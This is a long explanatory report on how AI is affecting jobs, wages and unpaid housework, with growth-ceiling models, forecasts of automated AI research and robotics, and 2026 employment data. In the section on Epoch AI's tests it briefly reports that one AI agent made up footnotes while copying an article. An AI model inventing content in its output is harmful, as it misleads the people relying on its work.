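Computer occupations score more than three times as high as cleaners and nearly six times as high as laundry workers. Cooks score 0.15 on this measure but zero on Anthropic's. They score above zero here because a person who asks how to prepare a dish shares a goal with a cook, even though the chatbot supplies only words. Tomlinson and colleagues found that AI is more likely to assist people with food preparation than to do it for them. Some of those people were probably cooking at home, since Copilot is a consumer product.

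The occupations rank in roughly the same order as in the 2023 ratings. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.73, so the ratings account for about half of the variation between occupations. Some results look strange. For example, baggage porters, bellhops and concierges together score 0.30, slightly more than computer occupations, presumably because concierges spend so much time giving people information.

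These conversations date from 2024, before AI agents became common. A newer Microsoft study, *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), covers about 5.5 million sessions with the version of Copilot that companies buy for their staff. People used it most for writing, and also for analysis, decisions and finding information. Even with better models and a different set of users, people still use these systems for information work.

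### Why use falls short of the ratings

One task rated as fully exposed is authorising drug refills and giving prescription information to pharmacies. Anthropic had not seen anybody use Claude for it, although a language model could probably speed it up. The company suggests that legal restrictions, the limits of the models, and the need for particular software and human checking all slow adoption.

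The usage figures suggest that missing software limits how much people use Claude. Tasks that a model could speed up on its own make up about 15% of all O*NET tasks but 68% of recorded Claude use. Tasks that also need extra software make up between 32% and 42% of all tasks, depending on whether people or GPT-4 did the rating, and 29% of use. People therefore use Claude five to seven times as much, per task, when the model alone is enough. Some of the difference may arise because tasks that need extra software are harder in other ways, but a model also can't help much with updating a company's records if it can't open them.

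Unreliable output reduces the time saved. If a report takes a person an hour to write, and an AI system drafts it in five minutes but the person needs 30 minutes to check the draft, the total is 35 minutes and the task no longer meets the 50% standard. If checking takes only ten minutes because the system is more reliable, the total falls to 15. Eloundou and colleagues make this point about law, where a model's usefulness depends on whether lawyers can trust its answers without going back to the original documents.

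Habits also affect whether AI is used. Both the human raters and GPT-4 struggled to rate meetings and negotiations, where AI could help in theory but several people would have to change how they work. They also struggled to rate tasks such as counselling, where rules or customs call for human judgement, and making reservations, which older software already handles. Many office tasks also depend on context that the AI system lacks, whereas METR's tests are self-contained.

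Programming has fewer of these obstacles. The work is already on a computer, the relevant context is often in the code, and automatic tests can catch many mistakes. This probably helps explain why programmers have the highest observed exposure.

AI can often do office tasks that nobody yet uses it for, so use could rise quickly as companies change their software and rules. But robots can't yet do most cooking, cleaning and laundry reliably in ordinary homes, so new rules or habits would make little difference to housework until the machines improve.

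### Limits of ratings and usage logs

Raters judged what language models could do in 2023, at about the time GPT-4 appeared, so some tasks they rated 0 may since have become feasible. Anthropic still uses these ratings to decide which tasks can count in its measure, so the measure could miss new uses of AI as well as manual work. Only 3% of recorded Claude use was for tasks rated 0, which suggests that the problem was still small when that use was recorded.

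Each usage log covers only one company's customers. According to Tomlinson and colleagues, people use Claude more for coding and mathematics and ChatGPT more for writing. Adding competitors' records to Anthropic's might therefore make programmers look less exposed and writers more exposed. Surveys can cover every supplier, but they usually record less detail. One that Tomlinson and colleagues cite found that nearly 40% of Americans used generative AI in late 2024, but that figure doesn't show what they used it for.

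Classifying conversations also involves judgement. Tomlinson and colleagues found only moderate agreement between their program's labels and human labels, and two people didn't agree much better with each other, because the work activities overlap. The logs can't show how much time a user saved or whether the user kept the answer.

Even when workers use AI, it does not necessarily replace them. Cash machines took over a central task of bank tellers, yet the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. AI is likely to change a job with a high exposure score, but the effect on employment also depends on how employers and customers respond.

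Unpaid housework is missing from all these measures because O*NET lists only paid occupations. The scores for paid cooks and cleaners are the nearest substitute, but a hotel housekeeper cleans many similar rooms, while a parent tidies one house where people keep moving things. Chatbot logs capture some of the planning for housework, such as choosing recipes, but not the cooking itself.

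## Employment, wages and unpaid work

If machines are taking over cognitive work first, office jobs should weaken before jobs in cleaning, care and building. As of late 2026, American data show this fairly clearly only for people in their early twenties trying to start careers in office work that AI can partly do. Employment of older workers in the same occupations has held up, and pay has hardly changed.

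### Fewer openings for young office workers

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of ADP's client firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time. It sorts occupations into fifths using the exposure ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, then measures how employment has changed since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

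| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 89% of its starting level, compared with 110% in less exposed jobs. The exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

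Firms reduced these jobs mainly by hiring fewer beginners. Young people already in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did workers in other occupations. Base pay changed at a similar rate in more and less exposed jobs, but it excludes bonuses and company shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where, according to Anthropic's usage logs, people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but it didn't fall in the same way where they mostly work alongside it. This suggests that automation may be part of the cause. The link with automation also weakened steadily with age, as one would expect if AI can do a beginner's tasks but not yet a senior colleague's.

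The 19% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, because ADP's clients include relatively few small firms and exposed occupations are overrepresented in the sample. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only about two in a large Census Bureau survey, with a margin of error that included zero. The two estimates were close in professional, information and financial services, at more than 20 points each, and furthest apart in education, health and public administration.

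*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used another national survey and found a relative decline of roughly an eighth in young people's employment in exposed jobs, after subtracting the corresponding change for older workers. But the number of young people in these jobs had barely changed, so most of the relative decline reflects growth in other groups that young people in exposed jobs did not share.

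### The occupational mix and the Danish records

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks at the whole American workforce. Its first report, in October 2025, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers explained in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They measured change in the mix of occupations with a dissimilarity index, which adds up the size of the change in each occupation's share of employment, whether up or down, and halves the total.

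Suppose clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8%, carers rise from 10% to 12%, and nothing else changes. The index is then (2 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2%, the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. The Yale Budget Lab found that the mix of US jobs was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the acceleration had begun before AI was in wide use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

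Denmark offers something the American studies lack, which is a record of who actually uses AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers, and linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. They then used a difference-in-differences method, which in its simplest form is:

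effect = (users' change since November 2022) − (non-users' change since November 2022)

If chatbot users' earnings rose by 8% and those of similar non-users by 7%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The actual estimates for earnings and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. They were also close to zero for daily users and for people who said chatbots saved them a lot of time.

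Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI as in America. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut junior jobs more than those that didn't. This is probably the best evidence that something other than AI caused at least the early part of the decline.

This evidence isn't decisive, because AI can reduce employment at firms that haven't adopted it. A translation agency, for example, may stop recruiting because its clients have started using chatbots. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss this and any other effect the two groups share. A 2025 American study of résumés and job advertisements also conflicts with this evidence, finding slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI. However, it inferred adoption partly from advertisements for AI skills, which is a cruder measure than asking workers.

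### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once the age groups are clear. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. Their employment grew 21 percentage points less than that of their less exposed peers:

10% × 57% × 21% = 1.2%

The missing jobs therefore amount to at most about 1.2% of the sample's workforce. An index of the whole occupational mix could easily miss a change that small. It would also miss a firm that replaced its junior programmers with senior ones, since the number of programmers would stay the same.

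The dates also matter, because the Danish records end in December 2024, before AI agents came into common use, while the payroll gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI kept widening until mid-2026.

Higher interest rates are the main rival explanation. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Research described in a Brookings review found that job advertisements fell faster in exposed occupations from 2022 onwards, which fits the rate rises better than the arrival of chatbots. But construction is very sensitive to interest rates and has little exposure to AI, so higher rates should have hurt some of the least exposed jobs most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate for the most exposed young workers changed little from 18%. The gap also kept growing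 after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

Exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed rose to about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. The end of the boom accounts for roughly 13 of those 30 points but does not explain the other 17.

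Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the biggest difference to the estimate, cutting it from 18% to 9%. The lower figure may be closer to the effect of AI if the pandemic harmed students' learning. But if AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the control also removes part of AI's effect.

Young people also suffer when firms stop hiring for any reason, because they don't yet have jobs to keep. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that recent graduates work in growing industries but face a market in which few people change jobs. It found no clear sign of a large fall in technology employment. If hiring recovers overall but not for beginners in exposed jobs, the hiring cycle can't be the whole explanation.

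Better still, a large employer could run an experiment in which a randomly chosen half of its offices get AI agents a year before the rest, then compare how many juniors each half hires. To count the jobs that AI destroys at competitors and suppliers, researchers would also need monthly records of every worker's age, occupation and employer, which the United States doesn't collect in one place.

AI's effects on jobs and pay appear earlier in freelance work, which has no long contracts or fixed salaries to delay them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Other research found that demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%. Salaries adjust more slowly, so employees' pay may still be affected even though no effect has appeared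 so far.

### Layoffs and the figures for November 2026

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.1% in October. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to about 178,000 people leaving the labour force. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add 90,000. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's wages bought the average worker slightly less.

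These figures alone are weak evidence about AI's effects. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to interest rates and inflation. Employers had added 165,000 jobs a month earlier, according to the first estimate in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Those gains included jobs in professional and business services, which include much exposed office work.

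*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The pace has been very uneven. In a separate count by the firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers blamed AI for 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

A company's stated reason for layoffs is weak evidence, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to poor sales. Layoff counts also leave out posts that companies never fill, where the payroll study found the effect. In June, Goldman used a model that doesn't rely on announcements to estimate that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month.

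AI has also created construction work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. The 208,000 layoffs can't meaningfully be subtracted from this estimate of a departure from trend, because they are a count of announcements. Many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

Goldman doesn't expect layoffs to stay low indefinitely. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the bank's economist Joseph Briggs points out that companies have tended to hold off on automation layoffs until recessions. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank expects employers to keep hiring and firing few people for another year.

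### Cleaning, care and the trades

The payroll study's least exposed occupations are mostly physical. Men in these occupations tend to do manual labour, and women tend to work in cleaning and health care. Employment in the three least exposed fifths of occupations grew by between 5% and 16% in every age group, so young people could still find work there. This is consistent with cognitive work being automated before physical work, although an ageing population needs more carers with or without AI.

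The national job figures for November are more mixed. Health care added 17,000 jobs and construction 8,000, but leisure and hospitality, which employs many cleaners and kitchen staff, lost 31,000. Specialist contractors who work on non-residential buildings gained 8,800 jobs, more than construction as a whole, so employment in the rest of the industry must have fallen slightly. Demand for the trades is strong where companies are building data centres, but that is not evidence of a general shift towards manual work.

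So far, the automation of office work has not clearly raised the pay of cleaners, carers and other physical workers relative to office workers. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew a little more slowly in exposed occupations. Starting pay for older recruits grew a little faster in those occupations, while exposure made no obvious difference for young recruits.

### Why manual work could take a growing share of spending

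In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why work that still takes as many hours as before becomes relatively expensive when other industries become much more productive. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but a barber now has to earn enough not to leave for another job.

Suppose a household buys ten hours of office services a week, such as accounting and legal advice, and ten hours of cleaning, all at $20 an hour. It spends $400, half of it on cleaning. AI then cuts the price of what used to be an hour of office services to $2. If the household still wants equal amounts of both, one unit of each costs $22, and $400 buys 18.2 units of each:

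- office services: 18.2 × $2 = $36
- cleaning: 18.2 × $20 = $364, or 91% of spending

Cleaning's share of the household's budget has risen from half to nine-tenths, although cleaners work exactly as they did before. The household is better off, but a tenfold fall in the price of one service lets it buy only 82% more of each. This limit also matters for the growth of whole economies. Because the household wants 82% more hours of cleaning, employers will have to compete for cleaners.

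The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input to production can make up for a lack of another. Here the inputs are office services and cleaning, and the household uses them to produce its standard of living. If the elasticity is σ, and the household starts by spending equally on both, then:

spending on cleaning ÷ spending on office services = 10¹⁻ᵠ, where φ = σ

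| Elasticity (σ) | Cleaning's share of spending |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (always equal amounts) | 91% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 9% |

If the elasticity of substitution between automated services and the work that machines can't do is below 1, that work takes a growing share of spending as the services get cheaper. If it is above 1, people buy so much more of the cheaper services that their share rises instead. Legal advice is no substitute for having a bathroom cleaned, which suggests a low elasticity for this pair. Other pairs are closer substitutes, since a cheap film at home can replace an evening in a restaurant.

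### What displaced office workers could do to pay

Baumol's argument assumes that workers in the fast-improving industries remain in demand, which forces other employers to match their pay. If AI replaces them instead, they will need work, and some will look for it in cleaning, care, driving and the trades. A rough rule for pay in manual jobs is:

% change in pay = (% change in demand − % change in workers) ÷ *e*

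Here *e* is the percentage by which employers cut jobs when pay rises by 1%. The rule assumes the existing workers stay whatever happens to their pay.

Goldman projects that AI could displace one in 11 workers, or about 9%. If manual jobs make up a third of employment and a third of the displaced workers move into them, the number of manual workers rises by 9%. If *e* is 0.5 and demand for manual work rises by 12%, pay goes up by 6%. If demand rises by only 5%, pay falls by 8%. Whether cleaners gain or lose therefore depends on a fairly small difference between the growth in demand and the growth in the number of workers, both of which are large and uncertain.

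Demand for cleaners and carers depends heavily on where the money from automation goes. A family that saves on accountancy may spend the difference on a cleaner, but profits that companies put into computer chips create little work for cleaners. Families that lose an office salary will probably cancel the cleaner and do the cleaning themselves. Governments pay for much of the care of old people, so carers' wages also depend on whether taxes on the new income reach care budgets.

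The number of newcomers depends on how hard the job is to enter. An electrician needs years of training and often a licence, which protects pay for a while. Cleaning needs little formal training, so its wages could fall first. Retirement would ease the pressure on wages, and the American labour force has already shrunk by a million people in a year. Capable robots would increase that pressure by reducing demand for manual workers just as more people were looking for manual jobs.

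Early evidence on workers moving into other jobs is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI initially had an employment rate 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. In Denmark, chatbot users who changed occupation mostly moved up, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. But these workers chose to use AI and mostly chose to move, whereas graduates who can't find office jobs have less choice.

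### Who bears the change

A degree used to be good protection against automation, but it now offers less to people starting their careers. In occupations where most workers are graduates, young people's employment has fallen by similar amounts regardless of how exposed their jobs are to automation. In occupations with few graduates, employment has fallen in the most exposed jobs and grown in the least exposed, a gap that extends to workers as old as 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect workers without degrees less well than it protects graduates.

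Older workers rarely lose their jobs to AI, but those who do can suffer badly. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's finding that displaced workers aged 35 and over were affected most and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer. Young people are losing chances to gain experience, which may harm them more over a career, though it will take years to find out.

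Women work in more exposed occupations than men at every age. In the payroll sample, employment has also weakened more among young women than among young men. If people who can't find office work follow the existing pattern of men's and women's jobs, many women will go into cleaning and care, where newcomers can most easily hold pay down. Men will more often go into manual labour, and some into trades that are harder to enter.

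Women also do most of the unpaid work, which these employment figures leave out and AI has hardly changed. If paid cleaning becomes more expensive, families who can no longer afford it will do more themselves, as housewives did when they took over servants' work a century ago. If displaced office workers make cleaning cheaper, households with secure incomes will be able to buy more free time, while their cleaners will earn less and still have their own housework to do.

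### Whether saved time reaches the home

AI saves some people time at work. In Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Very little of the saved time seems to become free time at home. Among chatbot users generally, 85% put saved time into other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Users' recorded hours didn't fall measurably, and the study could rule out a fall of more than 2%, or about 45 minutes in a normal Danish week of 37 hours.

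Official data on working hours can miss cases where someone working from home finishes early and does laundry before logging off. The survey answers suggest this is uncommon, but they are self-reported and date from 2024.

Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites a much bleaker figure from the workplace analytics company ActivTrak, which found that AI users worked 90 minutes a day longer than other people. People with heavy workloads have more reason to try AI, so this doesn't show that AI lengthened their day. A fair comparison would follow the same workers before and after they started using it.

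There is hardly any evidence on how much time chatbots save people in household planning, because chatbot logs don't record it. If a chatbot saved an average American couple half an hour a week by planning their meals and writing their shopping list, that would be less than 2% of the roughly 28 hours of housework they do. They could easily spend the saved time cooking something more elaborate.

Shorter working hours would make a larger difference. An office worker who saved an hour a day and went home that much earlier would gain five hours a week, compared with about 40 minutes from a robot vacuum. Employers would have to give up some of the extra output, and couples would still have to decide how to divide the housework.

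## What the order implies for AI timelines

If machines take over cognitive work first, at least two dates matter, though forecasts of powerful AI often give only one. The first is when AI can do everything people do through a computer, and the second is when machines can also cook, wire houses and lift patients. The economy might grow slowly or very fast between those dates, depending on how much it can gain while people still do the physical work and how soon AI that is good at research could produce capable robots.

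### Remote work and all work

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, defined remote work as work that someone can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection, a category close to cognitive work. He had the language model GPT-4o classify the tasks in the O*NET database, and it labelled 34% of them remote. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. An AI system that could do every remote task could therefore do about a third of all tasks but few whole jobs.

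The economists Dingel and Neiman had earlier estimated that 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of wages, could be done entirely from home. Their figure is probably higher because they asked what people could manage in a pandemic, when a video call with a doctor was an acceptable substitute for a visit. Wording can change a forecast much more than this. In 2023, AI researchers predicted that all jobs would be automated 69 years later than all tasks.

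Nor will AI master all remote tasks at once. In February 2026 a writer at Epoch AI gave AI agents three tasks from the organisation's own work, watched them fail, and forecast when they would succeed. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model | 10% | Late 2027 |
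| Analyse survey results and write a publishable article | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Copying the article takes a person about two hours and requires no insight, but one agent made up the footnotes and put the cursor in the wrong place. The writer didn't expect to be out of work by 2029, because each task that AI takes over leaves people doing something else. If AI prepares better questions for a podcast, for example, the interviewer's main contribution becomes the follow-up questions. Forecasting the end of a job from its current tasks therefore tends to give too early a date. Hong's later test, in which no leading model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, suggests that this caution was reasonable.

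### The limit on growth

A simple model shows how far output could rise if AI automated only cognitive work. It has two inputs, cognitive work *C* and physical work *P*, which both start at 1. The share of pay that goes to cognitive work at the start is *s*, and *e* is the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work. Output *Y* is then:

*Y* = [*s* × *C*ʳ + (1 − *s*) × *P*ʳ]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*e* − 1) ÷ *e*

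Suppose AI supplies unlimited cognitive work while physical work stays at 1. If *e* is below 1, *r* is negative, so *C*ʳ shrinks towards zero as *C* grows. Only the physical term remains, and output can't rise above a fixed multiple of its starting level:

highest output ÷ starting output = (1 − *s*)^(−*e*/(1 − *e*))

With *s* at 34% and *e* at 0.5, output can rise to at most 1 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.5, times its starting level, however many AI workers the data centres run. Most of that gain comes early, since ten times as much cognitive work already raises output by 44%.

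Displaced office workers can raise the ceiling on output by taking physical jobs. If 34% of workers do cognitive work and half of them switch, the physical workforce grows from 66% to 83% of all workers, an increase of about 26%. Once cognitive work is unlimited, output rises in proportion to physical work, so the ceiling also rises by about 26%.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Ceiling if nobody moves | Ceiling if half the displaced workers move |
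| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 1 or more | None | None |

The second column of ceilings assumes that a former analyst would be as productive on a building site as existing workers. The results also depend on *s*. If it were 46%, Dingel and Neiman's share of wages, the ceilings without movement between jobs would be 1.9 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 11.8 at 0.8. Economic output leaves out unpaid housework, so an economy could reach any of these ceilings while families still did all their own cooking and cleaning.

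### Why Barnett and Jones disagree

Barnett regards 0.5 as a pessimistic elasticity. He takes it from research on food, which a hungry person can't replace with better housing. At that elasticity, American output would roughly double if half the displaced workers moved. Doubling over a decade would mean growth of about 7% a year. He thinks an elasticity well above 1 is more likely and uses 10 as his optimistic case, in which a hundredfold increase in cognitive work would raise output about 30-fold. Even a tenfold rise in output within a decade would require growth of more than 25% a year.

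Barnett's main evidence is the pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home, yet output fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. He infers that remote work can replace much in-person work. But the people who went home were mostly those whose tasks moved easily, while nurses and warehouse workers kept working in person. The episode is therefore weak evidence on whether more remote work could make up for a shortage of bricklayers. Barnett concedes that much of the work may have been suitable for home all along, which would be a reason to raise *s* rather than *e*.

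He also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily employers can substitute skilled for unskilled workers. Most were between 1 and 3, and the reviewers' correction for publication bias suggested a value closer to 4. These estimates probably overstate how easily AI could substitute for physical labour, because graduates can do physical work that a language model can't, such as stacking shelves.

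In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economist Charles Jones and his co-author Tonetti (2026) reach a much lower figure. Using the same formula for the ceiling, with an elasticity of 0.3, and assuming that cognitive labour receives a third of national income, they calculate that unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by only 18%. They call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links".

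They base their choice of elasticity on estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They treat these as upper limits because the estimates include the gains firms make by automating more tasks. They also note that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously, as expected if the elasticity is below 1.

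Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. Infinite income can't be a literal forecast, but the difference between the two cases shows how much growth depends on the speed of automation. The historical estimates behind both cases are also fragile, because they rely on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks industries had automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

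Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. A blog summary of the essay (Conversable Economist, 2026) takes this to mean that the effects will be modest for a decade or two.

An elasticity below 1 still seems more likely for most physical work, as it did for legal advice and cleaning, but it may not be constant. People might at first spend their gains on things that need little physical work, such as entertainment and advice, and reach the limit only later. Economists have never observed a hundredfold increase in cognitive work, so nobody can say with much confidence where that limit is.

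### From automated research to robots

The ceilings assume that only people do physical work. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that automated research would soon make that assumption false. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) sets out three phases:

1. Companies keep scaling up their models until AI matches people at AI research.
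2. AI improves its own software inside data centres, faster and faster.
3. AI learns thousands of particular jobs from data about each one.

Forethought answers the objection that robots have far too little data by arguing that the second phase would produce a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. The method used to train a network on chess also worked for Go, although the chess network itself can't play Go. Similarly, the transformer, which was designed for text, also works for images and sound. A method that AI discovers on virtual tasks should therefore work on physical ones too. Companies could then collect the data for most jobs in a few months, so Goldberg's 100,000-year gap would no longer matter.

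Forethought accepts that a shortage of data would slow the second phase. AI would have no human examples better than its own work, and nobody would have written tutorials for the methods it had just invented. But if these problems lengthen every step by the same proportion, progress still accelerates. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes two-thirds as long as the one before. The whole series takes 36 months. If every step takes 50% longer, the series takes 54 months, but each step is still shorter than the last. Forethought is less confident about computing power, because some improvements work better in larger training runs. It concedes that a shortage of chips for those runs could very plausibly stop the explosion.

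People could do much of the physical work in the meantime. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe an "industrial explosion" that begins with human labour under AI direction, followed by machines that can build more machines, and then by manufacturing with atomic precision. In the first stage, a novice with a camera and an earpiece might repair a boiler by following an AI system's instructions. This would raise the ceiling on growth without robots. If AI direction made physical workers 50% more productive, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would rise from 1.5 to 2.3, or from 1.9 to 2.9 if half the displaced workers also moved into physical work. AI direction would help someone tracing an electrical fault more than someone mopping a floor.

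*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast the later growth could be. Binder uses official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017, along with the equipment each one held. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because there would be nobody to staff many more factories. If machines did all the work, the economy could put nearly all its output into more machines, and Binder calculates that output could then double about once a year. Allowing for construction delays, it would still double in under two years. The first doubling would take several years because today's economy has so few robots.

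Weak links matter less in his account. If people must still do one task in 20, he argues, workers from the other 19 can move into it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. With the same 5% of tasks left, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold increase, because it keeps the number of people doing those tasks fixed. The difference therefore depends largely on whether displaced workers can learn the remaining tasks.

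Binder's argument also depends on his claim that an AI that can do every remote job could operate a robot. Some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects behave. A reader of the essay in Inference Magazine added that people learn to control an unfamiliar robot in hours, so a much more capable AI should be able to learn this too.

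Robots with human pilots give some idea of what an AI pilot as good as a person would achieve with present hardware. Tau's cleaning robots and NEO were both slow even under human control. Such an AI would remove the operator's wage, which could make slow cleaning robots much cheaper, but it would not by itself make them quick or careful.

### What research agents achieved in 2026

Forethought's first phase is well under way. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that within a year or two a model would train its successor from start to finish, probably at a small scale first. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, given fairly vague instructions, has handled one stage of this for a smaller model, Luna. That stage was post-training, which follows a model's initial training on general text. Anthropic said in June that people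 made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its incremental research, but that AI could not yet design its own successor without help.

AI agents have become very good at problems with a clear score. Vals AI's *RSI Index* gives them 24 hours of experiments to compress a dataset as much as possible. Claude Fable 5.2 came within 0.6% of a strong human-written program, at a cost of $443. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, was 9% behind.

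AI agents do worse when they have to decide what is worth studying. Prime Intellect let agents run their own AI experiments without internet access and found large differences in how well models chose experiments and read noisy results. None found a fundamentally new method. The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers thought the papers were good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but not for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that in the test on two unpublished papers, a second model running in different software failed in the same way as the first.

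Research may therefore have weak links of its own. Suppose engineering makes up 80% of AI research, the elasticity is 0.5, and AI makes the engineering instant. Under the formula, research then becomes at most five times as fast. If trials on real robots make up half of robotics research and AI can't speed them up, robotics research becomes at most twice as fast. These shares are invented, but robotics probably gains less than software does from the same AI. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement in AI research is real but won't lead to a sudden takeoff.

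The evidence against the claim that an intelligence explosion has begun is stronger than the evidence against the claim that one could begin within a few years. Until recently, AI agents could not do the engineering by themselves. Their judgement might improve in the same way, though there are fewer ways to check it automatically.

### Physical tests and slow institutions

Even excellent researchers have to wait for some experiments. Inference Magazine gives the example of artificial skin for robot hands. AI could suggest materials and work out where to put the sensors, but somebody still has to use the skin heavily for a month to see whether it lasts. If a design needs 12 such rounds, each depending on the last, development takes a year however fast the AI is. Better predictions might cut the 12 rounds to six. Eliminating them would require a simulation accurate enough to replace the test,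 and according to the magazine, fast progress in robotics depends on this.

Narayanan, who disputed Moravec's paradox, and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor put more weight on institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it rather than when companies develop it, and that this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. They expect transformative effects "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

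Physical machines provide some of the best evidence that deployment is slow. Google's driverless car project took 11 years to open a fully driverless service to the public, and no company would insure the humanoid that Genatowski lived with. Faster AI research would not have shortened every part of this process, because companies learn about rare accidents by running machines for a long time among ordinary people, and insurers need that record before they can set a price.

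However, decades looks too long for some office work. Programmers took up AI within a few years, and Binder notes that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. He also argues that some country would allow robots, because a country that banned them would fall behind one that didn't. This argument is stronger for factories than for homes, because a government can allow robots in fenced-off factories and still keep them away from children without much harm to its industry.

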